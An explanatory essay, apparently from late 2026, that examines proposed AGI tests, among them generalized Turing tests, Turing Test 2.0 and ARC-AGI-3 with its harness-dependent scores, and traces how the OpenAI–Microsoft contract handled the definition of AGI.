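For a perfect imitator, the true value of d is zero, but the measured value would be above zero by chance in up to half of all experiments. A wider margin makes the relation more consistent but less informative, and at ε = ½ every agent matches every other.

The order also depends on which model judges. In a smaller set of games, one model judged how well others imitated a third. The three leading models ranked Opus, Gemini, GPT-5.4 when DeepSeek judged, and in the reverse order when Qwen did. Both orders come from few games, so the difference may also be partly noise. Still, the comparator so far doesn't seem to rank these models consistently by itself, and the ranking from averaged scores could change with a different set of models.

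It's also unclear what the scores measure. The judges tested mathematics, science, coding, logic or factual knowledge in 62.6% of the games with any questioning, far more often than Jones and Bergen's human judges did, but they probed identity, style or similar signs in 88.5%. Opus normally caught 24 of 25 imitations by Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model. When the researchers told Opus to ignore style and identity and to test at least one ability, it caught only 7. Asking it for the hardest questions it could check raised the number to 15. Opus evidently recognised itself largely by style and identity, though it could do better at testing abilities when told to ask harder questions.

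Other pairs of models changed less under these instructions, so style is only part of the explanation. But the agreement with benchmarks could arise because the better models of a given period are better at most things, including mimicry. An earlier study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), covered 25,650 Turing-like tests in language and vision and found that success at imitating people was only minimally correlated with standard measures of AI performance. The two results don't contradict each other, since the machines in the earlier study were older and had a different target, but they make it risky to assume that imitation always tracks ability.

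Mitropolsky calls indistinguishability "perhaps the only definition of (relative) intelligence". The later paper is more cautious and acknowledges that agreement with benchmarks doesn't establish that the game measures general intelligence. A ranking of models also doesn't show which of them, if any, count as AGI. One could add people to the ranking and call a model AGI when it matches them, but that would bring back Turing's original test and the disputes about it.

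### Making new knowledge out of old

The second design, *Turing Test 2.0* (Mappouras, 2025), compares what a system can do now with what it could do before, to check for an ability that nobody gave it. The machine doesn't imitate anyone in this test.

The definitions distinguish functional information, which a system can already use to carry out tasks, from non-functional information, which the system has but can't yet use. They define general intelligence as the ability to turn non-functional information into functional information. Mappouras's example is Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Turing knew how the machine encrypted messages, and he had many intercepted messages he couldn't read. He noticed that certain word patterns recurred in them, and by targeting those patterns he made the problem small enough to solve.

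Let F be the system's functional information, N its non-functional information, and i the extra information needed for a task T. A valid test follows three rules:

1. i ⊆ N: the system already contains the needed information.
2. i ∩ F = ∅: the system can't yet use it.
3. Nobody gives the system new information during the test.

A system that completes T under these rules has reached what Mappouras calls the General Intelligence Threshold. One success on one task is enough, however small the amount of new functional information. The tester only has to check whether the system completed T, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the system.

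Mappouras tried the idea on four chatbots from early 2025: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and Meta AI (Llama 4). He first asked them to draw an analogue clock showing half past six. All four could explain how the clock works and where the hands should be, which satisfies the first rule. Most clock pictures on the web show ten past ten or ten to three because those positions look attractive, so Mappouras assumed that the models hadn't learned to draw half past six. They mostly drew the hands in the usual advertising position. After hints and corrections, ChatGPT sometimes managed to draw a clock with a single hand pointing at the six.

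A second task was to draw a hexagonal stop sign. The models correctly described stop signs as having eight sides and hexagons as having six, but most of them drew octagons. ChatGPT sometimes succeeded after feedback but failed again in a new chat. Mappouras concludes that the models didn't understand their own descriptions.

That conclusion is too quick. Some of the models' difficulty may have been with drawing rather than with understanding clocks. Many people can describe a bicycle but can't draw one, and we don't say they don't understand what a bicycle is. The results are also too old to be a guide to the models of late 2026.

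The second rule causes more trouble, because AI companies don't publish their training data. If a newer model draws the clock correctly, it may have worked out how to do so, or its developers may have added pictures of clocks at half past six. Mappouras acknowledges that developers could close such gaps with better training data, and that this wouldn't count as general intelligence. But failing the test doesn't count against a system, since the system might pass another test or the same one later. So in practice, neither a pass nor a failure on the clock test would show whether a system has general intelligence.

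Mappouras proposes two stricter designs that don't depend on guesses about training data:

- **Single-discipline test.** Train a model only on music written before about 1800, for example, and see whether it produces a style that people invented later.
- **Generational test.** Let one model produce all the training data for a second, the second for a third, and so on. The last model passes if it can do a task that the first could not.

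Researchers have trained models on other models' output for different reasons, and several of these experiments ended in "model collapse", in which the later models produce little but noise. Adding real data at each step can prevent the collapse, but it breaks the third rule. That rule may be stricter than it looks, because people make many of their discoveries by observing the world, and a model that learns only from its predecessor's output can't do that.

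The idea behind the test is good, and the mathematical problems that AI systems have recently been the first to solve suit it much better than clocks do. If those systems had no outside help, they have arguably passed the test.

But this also shows how low the threshold is. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of Go, played against itself and became stronger than any human player. It arguably turned information it couldn't use at first into a skill, without anyone teaching it. Yet it could play only the board games its developers had trained it on. A single new ability in one field may well be a sign of intelligence, but the "general" in AGI refers to breadth, which this test doesn't measure.

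### Discovering the hardware from inside

*We need a new Turing test* (Tsementzis, 2026) takes its test from science fiction. Dimitris Tsementzis, a former logician who founded the AI company hLevel, wrote it in response to excitement over Moltbook, an online forum whose users are AI agents. The agents' talk of identity and secret languages impressed many people, but Tsementzis thought prompting, repetition and training data explained it better than any new kind of mind. A useful test would have to distinguish the effects of prompting, repetition and training data from signs of a new kind of mind.

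In Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam", artificial beings live inside a computer program. They experience the computer's limits as laws of nature, much as we experience the speed of light. Tsementzis proposes testing whether a real AI system can discover such laws. His example is the system's "speed of thought", the shortest time in which it can produce the next token (a word or part of a word) after an input of, say, ten tokens.

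The test has six phases:

1. Testers start the system without telling it what hardware it runs on.
2. They ask it to find its speed of thought and to form a theory that it can check.
3. The system examines its own processes for clues.
4. It runs experiments, for instance by varying the length of its input.
5. It states its theory and its results.
6. The testers compare its answer with the true performance of the hardware.

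The system may not look up its specifications, use a timer or rely on human help. It also has to succeed on several different machines, because Tsementzis thinks an intelligence that really models its world should be able to do so in any world. As with Mappouras's test, people check the result, but they compare it with a measurement, which leaves little room for opinion. Tsementzis reports no trial and doesn't say how accurate the answer has to be.

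The ban on timers may make the task impossible as described. The fourth phase calls for comparing response times, which a system cannot measure without a clock. If it counts time by the tokens it produces, its speed will always be one token per token, whatever hardware it runs on. To learn more, it would need a second process that runs at an independent pace. It could then count how many steps of one process fit into a step of the other, but this would give it a ratio, not a number of seconds. Tsementzis sees part of this difficulty and warns that the system and its testers may have no common language in which to state the answer.

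People couldn't pass an equivalent test by introspection. Nobody had discovered the speed of nerve signals that way before Hermann von Helmholtz measured it around 1850, using frogs' nerves and precise instruments. So a system could fail the test and still be as intelligent as we are. Passing wouldn't show breadth either, because an engineer could build a program that only measured its own hardware. Tsementzis instead claims that a system which passes deserves to be called a "world model", and he prefers the term "artificial sentience" for what it would demonstrate.

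### Giving up people as the measure

In August 2026 the journal Science published a case for abandoning the contest with humans altogether. Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues, in *The next Turing tests*, argue that researchers should stop measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, explains their three alternatives:

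- **Diversity** is whether a system has the right mix of abilities, behaviours, strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Systems can then be good in different ways, instead of all standing on one ladder that leads up to human level and beyond.
- **Partnership** is whether working with the system makes people more capable over the long run, or leaves them dependent on it and less skilled.
- **Systemicity** is whether using the system benefits society as a whole, beyond its immediate results for one user.

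Suppose a hospital wants a system to help read X-rays. For diversity, it would check that the system finds tumours and flags doubtful images, and it wouldn't need to test unrelated skills such as writing poetry. For partnership, it could compare radiologists who have used the system for two years with colleagues who haven't, then switch the system off to see whether the first group had become worse at reading X-rays unaided. For systemicity, it would have to look at effects such as unnecessary operations or longer queues elsewhere in the health service. Each of these studies is possible, though the last would be slow and hard to interpret. The Science article is a policy proposal and doesn't report an experiment.

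The proposal grew out of wider dissatisfaction with Turing's test. In October 2025, King's College, Cambridge, where Turing had studied, hosted a conference on the test's 75th anniversary. King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* lists three of the article's seven authors on the programme. The E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* quotes James Manyika of Google as asking, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?" Its *From Imitation to Insight* reports a consensus that the test isn't dead but has become "a limiting metaphor", and calls for tests of how systems learn, reason and affect people.

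There is also a practical argument that a developer who aims for a high win rate in a Turing test is working to make people more likely to trust machines too much. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* describes an anniversary meeting whose speakers worried that people do this once a machine seems intelligent. Their examples included law firms whose AI-written briefs contained made-up material. GPT-4.5's gain from its persona gives some support to the worry.

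These three measures may be the right goals for developers, but no combination of scores on them would show whether a system is AGI. A pocket calculator does well on all three, since it suits its role, helps people who work with figures, and probably makes society better off, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. A system that could do everything people can do might score badly on partnership, because its users would stop practising their own skills, and badly on systemicity if it put millions out of work.

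Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues could answer that the question isn't worth asking. Turing set a good precedent for this when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a different question. That answer is enough for someone choosing a system for a hospital, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose question resolves on the arrival of AGI, or anyone who wants to know whether a company's announcement is true. Rahimov and colleagues, by contrast, want to fix the failings of current Turing tests rather than drop the test. They think a well-designed version would demand human-level intelligence across a wide range of tasks.

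### Judge, comparison, time and pass mark

| Design | What it compares | Who judges | What counts as a pass | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Turing Test | One agent's imitation with the agent it imitates | A copy of the imitated agent | The judge does no better than chance plus a margin | Thousands of games among nine models |
| Turing Test 2.0 | What a system can do with what it could do before | A tester who checks the task | One new ability without outside information | Clock and stop-sign drawings by four chatbots |
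| Tsementzis's test | A system's theory of its hardware with the real hardware | People with measurements | A correct answer on several machines | No reported trial |
| *The next Turing tests* | A system with the needs of its role, its users and society | Depends on the role | No single pass mark | A policy proposal without a trial |

Anyone who designs a new test has to settle the same four matters. One is the choice of **judge**, which is harder than it looks. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* found that simple AI judges were better than people at telling human answers from machine answers, and GPT-5 also did better than people in the study by Zhao and colleagues. But an AI judge may spot a pattern of punctuation that doesn't matter to users, and GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise itself. Using a mix of judges makes a test depend less on any single one, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026)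 proposes a symmetric test with several people and several AI systems.

What a test compares limits what a pass can show. Since AGI means matching people, a test with no people in it can't establish AGI without further argument. Mitropolsky and colleagues would need to show that a model at the top of their ranking is as able as a person, and Mappouras would need to show that one new ability implies many others. If a test does include people, its designer still has to decide which people, and whether the machine has to resemble them or only perform as well as they do.

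The **time** a judge has can reverse the verdict. When Mitropolsky and colleagues limited the number of questions, Opus caught Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one question and 90% of the time after three or more. When Opus could choose when to stop, it caught the imitation only 22 times out of 40 (55%). These samples are small, but they suggest that a judge may stop too early if no minimum is set. Extra questions did not help a weak judge such as Ministral. Halden's forgetfulness would not show in a single sitting, however many questions the judge asked, so the designer also has to decide whether the judge comes back later.

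An experimenter also has to choose a **pass mark** before seeing the results, even if any exact threshold is arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues say. Jones and Bergen's rule requires a win rate not significantly below 50%, which is easier to satisfy with fewer games. The comparator's rule requires the judge's true success rate to stay below a fixed limit, which takes more games to show. If the limit is 55% and the judge is right in exactly half of the games, the experimenter needs about 270 games to be 95% confident that the true rate is under the limit. Mitropolsky and colleagues played between 50 and 80 games for each pair of models.

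## ARC-AGI-3, a test replaced each time it is passed

The AI researcher François Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation build puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI can't, and when AI catches up they build new ones. They set a pass mark for each test but don't treat a pass as proof of AGI. ARC-AGI-3, the third series, came out in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI used the result to support its talk of an AGI era. The foundation was already considering what to test next.

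### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet proposed his definition of AGI in 2019. As *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes that definition, AGI is a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves new problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. The foundation's technical report on the third series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

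If two people reach the same skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after five thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A list such as the AGI Score mostly records what a system can do, whereas Chollet asks how much experience it needed to learn it. He could agree that Chen and colleagues' two chess masters are equally good at chess and still consider the faster learner more intelligent.

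Nobody can test every skill a human can acquire, so ARC Prize looks for counterexamples. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that regular people find easy and AI finds hard. If E(t) means that ordinary people find task t easy, and P(t) that the system can do it, the condition is

AGI if and only if, for every task t, E(t) implies P(t)

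A system isn't AGI if it can't do even one task that people find easy. Doing a thousand such tasks doesn't prove that it is AGI, because it might fail the next one. Each test in the series therefore adds a necessary criterion to a list that has no end.

### How this differs from a judge's questions

A judge in an adversarial Turing test also searches for weaknesses, but can follow up on a suspicious answer within seconds. ARC Prize takes months to build a series and can't change a game halfway through to probe an apparent weakness in a model.

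But ARC Prize can check its tasks on people first, whereas a judge may wrongly assume that anyone could answer a certain question. ARC Prize gives each candidate game to about ten members of the public and keeps it only if at least two finish it.

The games also contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things move with a purpose. Children typically have this knowledge by the age of four. This restriction avoids much of French's seagull problem, because a machine doesn't need human associations or a human manner to win. It also makes the test much narrower than a conversation, in which a judge can ask about anything.

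The judge in a Turing test must give a verdict when the session ends. ARC Prize's search for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI has no set end, so it can show at any time that a system isn't AGI but can never conclusively show that it is.

### What happens in a game

The first two ARC-AGI series used static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead has 135 small video games.

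The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, along with a list of available actions, which may include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do, what the coloured shapes are, or what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks.

One of the public games, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player doesn't know this and has to press a key, see which shape moves, notice that some cells block it, guess where it should go, and find out what happens when it meets a guard. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones, so someone who got through a level by luck will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

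ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco to find out how many actions people need. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could try each game only once. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for that level is

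(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If people typically need 20 actions and the model needs 40, it scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed 100%.

The formula penalises blind trial and error, but it also makes low scores look worse than they may be. A model that finished the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as people, would score

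(1/4)² × 1/15 ≈ 0.4%

ARC Prize also announced that humans can solve 100% of the games. The Decoder warned at the launch that the human and machine figures are not on the same scale. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, however many moves they took.

A typical person would fall well short of 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The private games that determine official scores are harder. The human standard is therefore a composite of whoever succeeded at each level. It is much less demanding than the composite of experts that Chen and colleagues rejected, because its members are ordinary people who spent a few minutes on each game. Still, few of them could match it in every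 game.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1% in May. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores, depending on the harness around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores the foundation published in December.

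| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement.

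Smaller systems improved too. ARC Prize runs a competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware, and the winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses about a game with short sequences of moves, then saved the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files it could consult later. But its designer built it for these puzzles, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a model not prepared for them.

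### What the two harnesses measure

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write in them. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the conversation when it gets long.

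OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple puzzle games. According to a summary of OpenAI's explanation by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves but not of the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so about forty pictures would reach that limit.

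When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game that eight of eleven human testers had finished, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

Astra's results fit this explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, $18,817 instead of $26,098. For these games, keeping track of earlier moves evidently mattered more than reasoning longer about each one.

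ARC Prize uses the standard harness score to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the adapter score to show what a model can do with the tools its developer provides. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the standard harness.

That last requirement seems too strict. The people in San Francisco didn't forget their reasoning after every move, and a test that made them do so would have seemed an unfair measure of their intelligence. The adapter is the better comparison for judging whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people do. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, and it tests a real skill, deciding what is worth writing down.

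A harness can also contain much more human help than Astra's did. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99%, but the public games are easier and anyone can study them while designing a harness. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

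Before launch, ARC Prize had seen a harness from Duke University raise Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at zero on another. The harness's designers had worked with only a few of the games, and their strategies didn't carry over to all the rest. The launch rules excluded special harnesses from the official leaderboard because a high score might reflect the designers' intelligence more than the model's. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games and uses features available to any developer.

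### Fewer moves than people

Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By the test's measure, it learned the games more efficiently than the people who set the baseline.

ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually won. Instead, the strongest models tended either to miss the point of a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes show part of how it played efficiently. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a puzzle with sliding parts.

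Whether Astra was as efficient as a human depends on what is measured. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. Counting moves is reasonable because it measures how much experience of the game a player needed, which is what Chollet's definition is about, and because it is one of the few measures that apply equally to brains and computers. Comparing costs gives a different result. The $18,817 run covered 55 games at about $342 each, roughly 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $13 per game attempted.

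The testers also had little reason to use fewer actions. They earned $5 for finishing a game, however many actions they took, and had about twenty minutes per game. People with unlimited time and a bonus for using fewer actions would probably have set a stricter baseline. Astra's margin is large enough that it might still have beaten them, but nobody has run that comparison.

A high score also leaves much of the definition untested. The definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, including playing the violin and running a farm, which take years to learn. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes minutes, and the player never has to return to it. The forgetful Halden could score 100%, because each game would end before it forgot the rules. ARC Prize itself notes that, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

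### The charge of moving the goalposts

Critics of such a series can point to an apparent double standard. When ARC Prize published its human results in the spring, it used the models' low scores as evidence, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize praised the result but declined to call Astra AGI.

Replacing the test each time it is passed involves no contradiction if passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, just as drivers must pass an eye test but need more than that to get a licence. ARC Prize also explained its approach in advance. The technical report describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions of the test. ARC Prize had said at launch that a saturated score, one so high that the test no longer separates the best systems, wouldn't prove AGI. Chollet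 had given his condition about easy tasks more than a year earlier.

ARC Prize changed some rules after the launch, but the changes helped the models, which suggests that it was not determined to deny AI progress. The original human baseline was the second-best player on each level, which critics considered unfair. In April ARC Prize replaced it with the median player, which raised scores slightly. In September it began to publish results from the Provider Adapter alongside those from the standard harness, although its launch rules had allowed only the basic harness.

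Another reason to replace an old test is that models may have learned its contents. Replacing it for this reason doesn't in itself raise the standard. While solving a puzzle from the second series, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours that ARC Prize's number codes stand for, though nobody had told it the codes. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained many such puzzles. They can't tell whether this was deliberate, or how much it helped.

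But ARC Prize changes the kind of test as well as the questions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that each version addressed limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. The charge that ARC Prize is moving the goalposts is more convincing if the new tasks are also harder for people. Two people who tried the private tasks in the first version scored 97% and 98%. An average task took people about 30 seconds in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. In the third, people failed to finish most of the public games they tried. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a game has several levels and there were few early testers. Still, "easy for regular people" seems to describe the latest tasks less well than the first ones.

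### What the series can establish without a final pass

The series can support a claim of AGI only indirectly, through failed attempts to find another gap. Suppose that if an easy task beyond AI's reach exists, a determined team has an 80% chance of finding one within a year. If we start with even odds that such a task exists, the probability after a year of fruitless searching is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

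After a second year of failed searching, again with an 80% chance of finding such a task if one exists, the probability that one exists falls to about 4%. This would be strong evidence, though not proof, that no such task exists. But nobody knows the real chance of finding one. A team that looked only at grid puzzles would learn little about kitchens or friendships, so its failure to find a gap would be weaker evidence. The searchers must also want to succeed, and a foundation that ran out of money or ideas would stop finding gaps even if some remained.

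The series has been useful for showing what AI lacked at a given time and how long the gap lasted. Most approaches failed on the first test for five years. The winning competition score on the second rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Scores on the third rose from under 1% to 99.9% in just over five months. This acceleration could come partly from companies paying more attention to the tests, but memorising answers can't account for it because the private games were new to the models.

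ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. ARC Prize accepts that AI can now work through famous open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and cites the recent proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes equations. In September, ARC Prize also said that a future benchmark might measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.

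These plans show a difference between ARC Prize's two accounts of AGI. Some humans learn to invent important things, so this counts as a skill under the account that includes "any skill a human can" acquire. It wouldn't count under Chollet's condition, which covers only tasks that ordinary people find easy. ARC-AGI-4 will continue the method of the first three series if it requires small inventions that most people can manage in a few minutes, such as a new way around an unfamiliar obstacle. If it requires ideas that most people never have, a model could fail it and still do everything that ordinary people find easy.

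## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract and why the definition stays contested

ARC Prize can keep looking for gaps without ever declaring that AGI has arrived, but a contract that gives one company certain rights "until AGI" needs a way to determine when that happens. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for years and changed it repeatedly before apparently giving up on tying rights to AGI.

### From a charter to a contract

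OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The next year Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted on tying Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, and announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a deal like this needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

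A system that acts only when someone gives it a task probably isn't AGI under the charter's wording, because it isn't highly autonomous. The system must also outperform human workers, not just match them. A system that did most paid work better than people would qualify even if it couldn't raise a child or tell a joke. But the charter doesn't specify which workers the system has to beat, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or pay. Mann's test counts pay, so a system could pass it by doing only a quarter of a town's jobs.

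Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed in a 2024 lawsuit that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan. If he was right, a licence limited to pre-AGI technology wouldn't have covered those models.

### The $100 billion threshold

The companies had a more concrete definition but hadn't published it. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion, according to the passage that Willison quotes. The Decoder, citing the same article, reports that the systems must also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

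A system could meet either the profit condition or the charter's definition without meeting the other, and it would not qualify as AGI if both were required. A program that only chooses advertisements could meet the profit condition by earning its owner $100 billion, but it would not meet the charter's definition. A system that can do nearly every job better than people would meet that definition, but it might never make a profit if competition forced its owner to sell it at cost.

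The threshold makes little sense as a measure of intelligence but more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the early investors everything they had a claim to.

It also matters whether the systems must have earned the money or only be able to earn it. OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit before 2029, according to The Decoder. Suppose it made $10 billion that year and $10 billion more in each following year. The total would reach the threshold at the end of 2032:

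10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = $100 billion

If the definition of AGI required actual profits, OpenAI could have met it earlier by raising prices or delayed meeting it by buying more computers. If the ability to earn those profits was enough, someone would have had to forecast them, and the two companies would have had opposite reasons to bias the forecast.

### An expert panel, then a date

OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a later declaration. While the companies were renegotiating, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring it, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press report. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AI could reach such a benchmark at all, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Fletcher and Khan note that a contractual threshold can reward companies for delaying or being vague,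 even when the technology stays the same.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a compromise under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. As TechRadar pointed out, OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. But the announcement didn't name the experts, explain who would choose them or give the definition they would apply, so outsiders couldn't know whether the panel would look at work, profits or something else. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed, again without giving the definition.

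Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the published terms. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, where software developers could pay to use OpenAI's models.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
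| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

The October terms had already made the panel's verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its licence even after AGI. On an earnings call that month, Microsoft told investors that the payments and the exclusive rights would last "until AGI or through 2030", so both would expire at the end of 2030 even without AGI.

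In the April announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes its payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's business, conclude that the AGI clause is gone. This is an inference, because the announcement doesn't mention AGI, and the fate of the research methods is unclear. But the wording is hard to read any other way for the payments and the licence. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap on the payments at $38 billion. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" in September. His statement therefore put none of these payments at risk.

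### Which humans, and for what purpose

The companies' public definitions differ in almost every term. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition of AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". They also quote Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who describes AI that can match people at "all tasks". OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people, but limits the comparison to most economically valuable work.

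None of these definitions specifies which people to compare a system with. Suppose a typical adult can correctly diagnose 10 of 100 medical cases, a family doctor 70, and a group of specialists who each take the cases in their own field 95. A system that diagnoses 80 correctly is far better than the adult, somewhat better than the doctor and worse than the specialists together. Testing it on another thousand cases would make the 80% more precise but wouldn't settle which comparison to use. Giving up the comparison with people, as Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues propose, would avoid this problem, but it would also replace the question of whether a system matches human ability with a different one.

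Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The surveys predate the models of 2026, and full automation could come somewhat later than machines capable of it. But jobs consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how the experts understood the questions more than what they knew about AI.

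People also need definitions for different purposes. The parties to a contract need one that independent judges can apply and neither side can manipulate. A forecaster does better with a definition based on something that changes measurably over time. Researchers who only want a common vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. A safety regulator wants an early warning and will accept some false alarms.

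Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit if the system turns out not to be AGI, and failing to prepare costs 20 units if it does. If p is the probability that the system is AGI, the regulator should prepare when

20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21 ≈ 5%

If wrongly declaring AGI and wrongly denying it would be equally harmful under a contract, the parties should treat AGI as having arrived only when its probability exceeds 50%. Experts who put the probability at 30% should therefore advise the companies to carry on under the existing terms, even while advising the regulator to prepare. The two pieces of advice are consistent, but a newspaper might well report that the experts couldn't decide whether AGI had arrived.

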